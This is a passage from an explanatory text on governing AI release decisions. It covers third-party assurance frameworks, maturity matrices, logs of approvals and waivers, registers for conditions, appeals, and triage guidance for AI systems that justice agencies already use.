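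This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because Surve and colleagues worked from public reports of a failure. They could assess only 51 of their 159 audit questions, and 50 of those were nonconformities. They also tried the method on an invented robot company that met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90%. Only 49 of those 143 (34%) had strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination. The 34% depends on cut-offs the researchers chose, and other cut-offs gave 22% to 46%. Even so, a governance board that sees only the 90% could easily approve too much.

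### Making assessments comparable

A governance board can compare systems only if different reviewers grade them alike. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a common format for people outside the team that builds and runs a system. They call the process "assurance" because it looks at how people built the system as well as how it performs, and because it aims to improve the system while there is still time. The format has four parts:

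- a responsibility matrix, which specifies how far each group, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, should be involved at each stage
- interview questions to find out whether each group did its part
- a maturity matrix, which grades the work at each stage
- a template for the final report, adapted from business accounting

The maturity matrix, hosted by DSSG (Data Science for Social Good), has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry leading", and grades process and outcome separately. The process grade for alternatives, for example, depends on how thoroughly the team explored the existing approach and options without AI. The outcome grade depends on whether there is good reason to believe the system beats those alternatives. Amsterdam's Smart Check might have scored well on process, because it was compared with caseworkers, and badly on outcome.

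When the two grades differ, the decision depends on which one is poor. If the process is good but the outcome is poor, the governance board can refuse release with some confidence. If the process is poor but the outcome appears good, the board knows too little, and a silent run like Duke's would be better than either releasing the system or refusing it. The matrix still needs editing because its top grade for using stakeholders' input, read literally, goes to a team that has used none of it.

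Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, a tool that tags documents at a large private firm and one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different settings and helps identify problems specific to each system. They also found that it has to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters. This is too little evidence to show that another assessor would give the same grades, especially since the framework's designers ran both trials.

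The telephone company could test whether its approvers apply the criteria consistently by giving three of them the files from ten old cases, without the decisions, and asking each for an outcome. If they disagree on four of the ten, the company needs to rewrite the criteria before comparing one department's refusals with another's. Agreement would not show that the approvers were right, because all three may overlook the same problem.

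### Decision records, conditions and appeals

Ojewale and colleagues propose a log with three kinds of entry for human decisions. An approval authorises a version or a wider rollout. A waiver allows a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. In an attestation, someone vouches for a claim, such as that the evaluation is complete. Each entry includes an owner, a reason, the systems it applies to, any limits and links to the evidence.

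In the invented hospital case, investigators need to know who approved expanding the note-writing assistant's use beyond a few early adopters. Limits on who may use a system often loosen this way, one reasonable addition at a time. Each expansion should therefore need its own approval, even if that takes only a minute.

Conditions also need a register, because a test due in March is easy to miss if it is recorded only in meeting minutes. Suppose 40 of the company's 120 systems have four conditions each, and each condition has a 95% chance of working on a given day, independently of the others. On an average day, about seven of the 40 systems would be running with at least one broken condition. No single owner would be alarmed by this, but the governance board should be. The register should show the board which conditions are overdue or broken and which owners are often late.

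If a trial's approval has an expiry date, it lapses unless somebody renews it, instead of continuing until somebody objects. Renewal should require new evidence about what happened during the trial. Staggering the dates prevents 50 approvals from expiring in the same month, when the governance board might renew them all without reviewing each one carefully.

Testers, risk staff and customers' representatives should be able to appeal against approvals, just as product teams can appeal against refusals. Suppose the governance board makes 100 decisions, wrongly refusing five systems and wrongly approving five. If product teams appeal against every refusal, and appeals correct four of the five wrong ones, one wrong refusal and five wrong approvals remain. An appeal process that only product teams use therefore makes the company more permissive, even if every appeal is decided correctly. Someone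 who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, and the existing conditions should stay in force until the appeal is decided.

### Systems that are already in use

When an organisation first draws up an inventory, it will find systems that nobody formally approved. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems* recommends that US justice agencies in this position begin with triage. They immediately assess any system that influences detention, sentencing or release, monitors individuals, or has led to complaints, errors or legal challenges. Systems with sensitive data, suspected differences between demographic groups, major updates or a contract near renewal come next. Administrative systems with little effect on individuals can wait for the regular schedule.

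Complaints are a useful signal, but people in detention may not know that software played a part in their case, so an agency should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a system works. The Council largely avoids this problem by putting every system that affects liberty in the top group, whether or not anyone has complained.

For each system, the agency then asks whether it would approve the system if someone proposed it today. There are four possible results:

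| Scenario | What the agency does | Nearest release outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: passes with its current safeguards | Documents the result and monitors the system | Deploy |
| B: passes but needs more safeguards | Sets a timeline for adding them and seeks contract changes if needed | Deploy with constraints |
| C: would be classed as "generally avoid" if new | Looks for alternatives and plans a transition; if there are none, applies maximum safeguards | Do not deploy, but with a delay |
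| D: prohibited | Stops using it and plans how to continue the work without it | Do not deploy |

The decision record must state whether the agency will continue, modify or discontinue the system, who approved the decision, any conditions, and the date of the next assessment. If the agency finds gaps, it also writes a plan with deadlines, the people responsible, and measures to reduce the risk in the meantime.

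Scenario C is the difficult one because it covers systems that the agency would probably refuse if they were new but keeps because people depend on them. Some delay in withdrawing them is reasonable, since a jail that switches off its scheduling software overnight may hold people past their release dates. But an agency can easily claim that it has no alternative. Staff made nearly all of these decisions without AI until fairly recently, so an alternative usually exists, and the agency lacks the money or staff to return to it. The Council requires leadership-level review before the agency renews the contract for such a system. If the contract has four years left, the agency could spend a long time using a system that it would not approve today, so it should set an earlier review date in the decision record.
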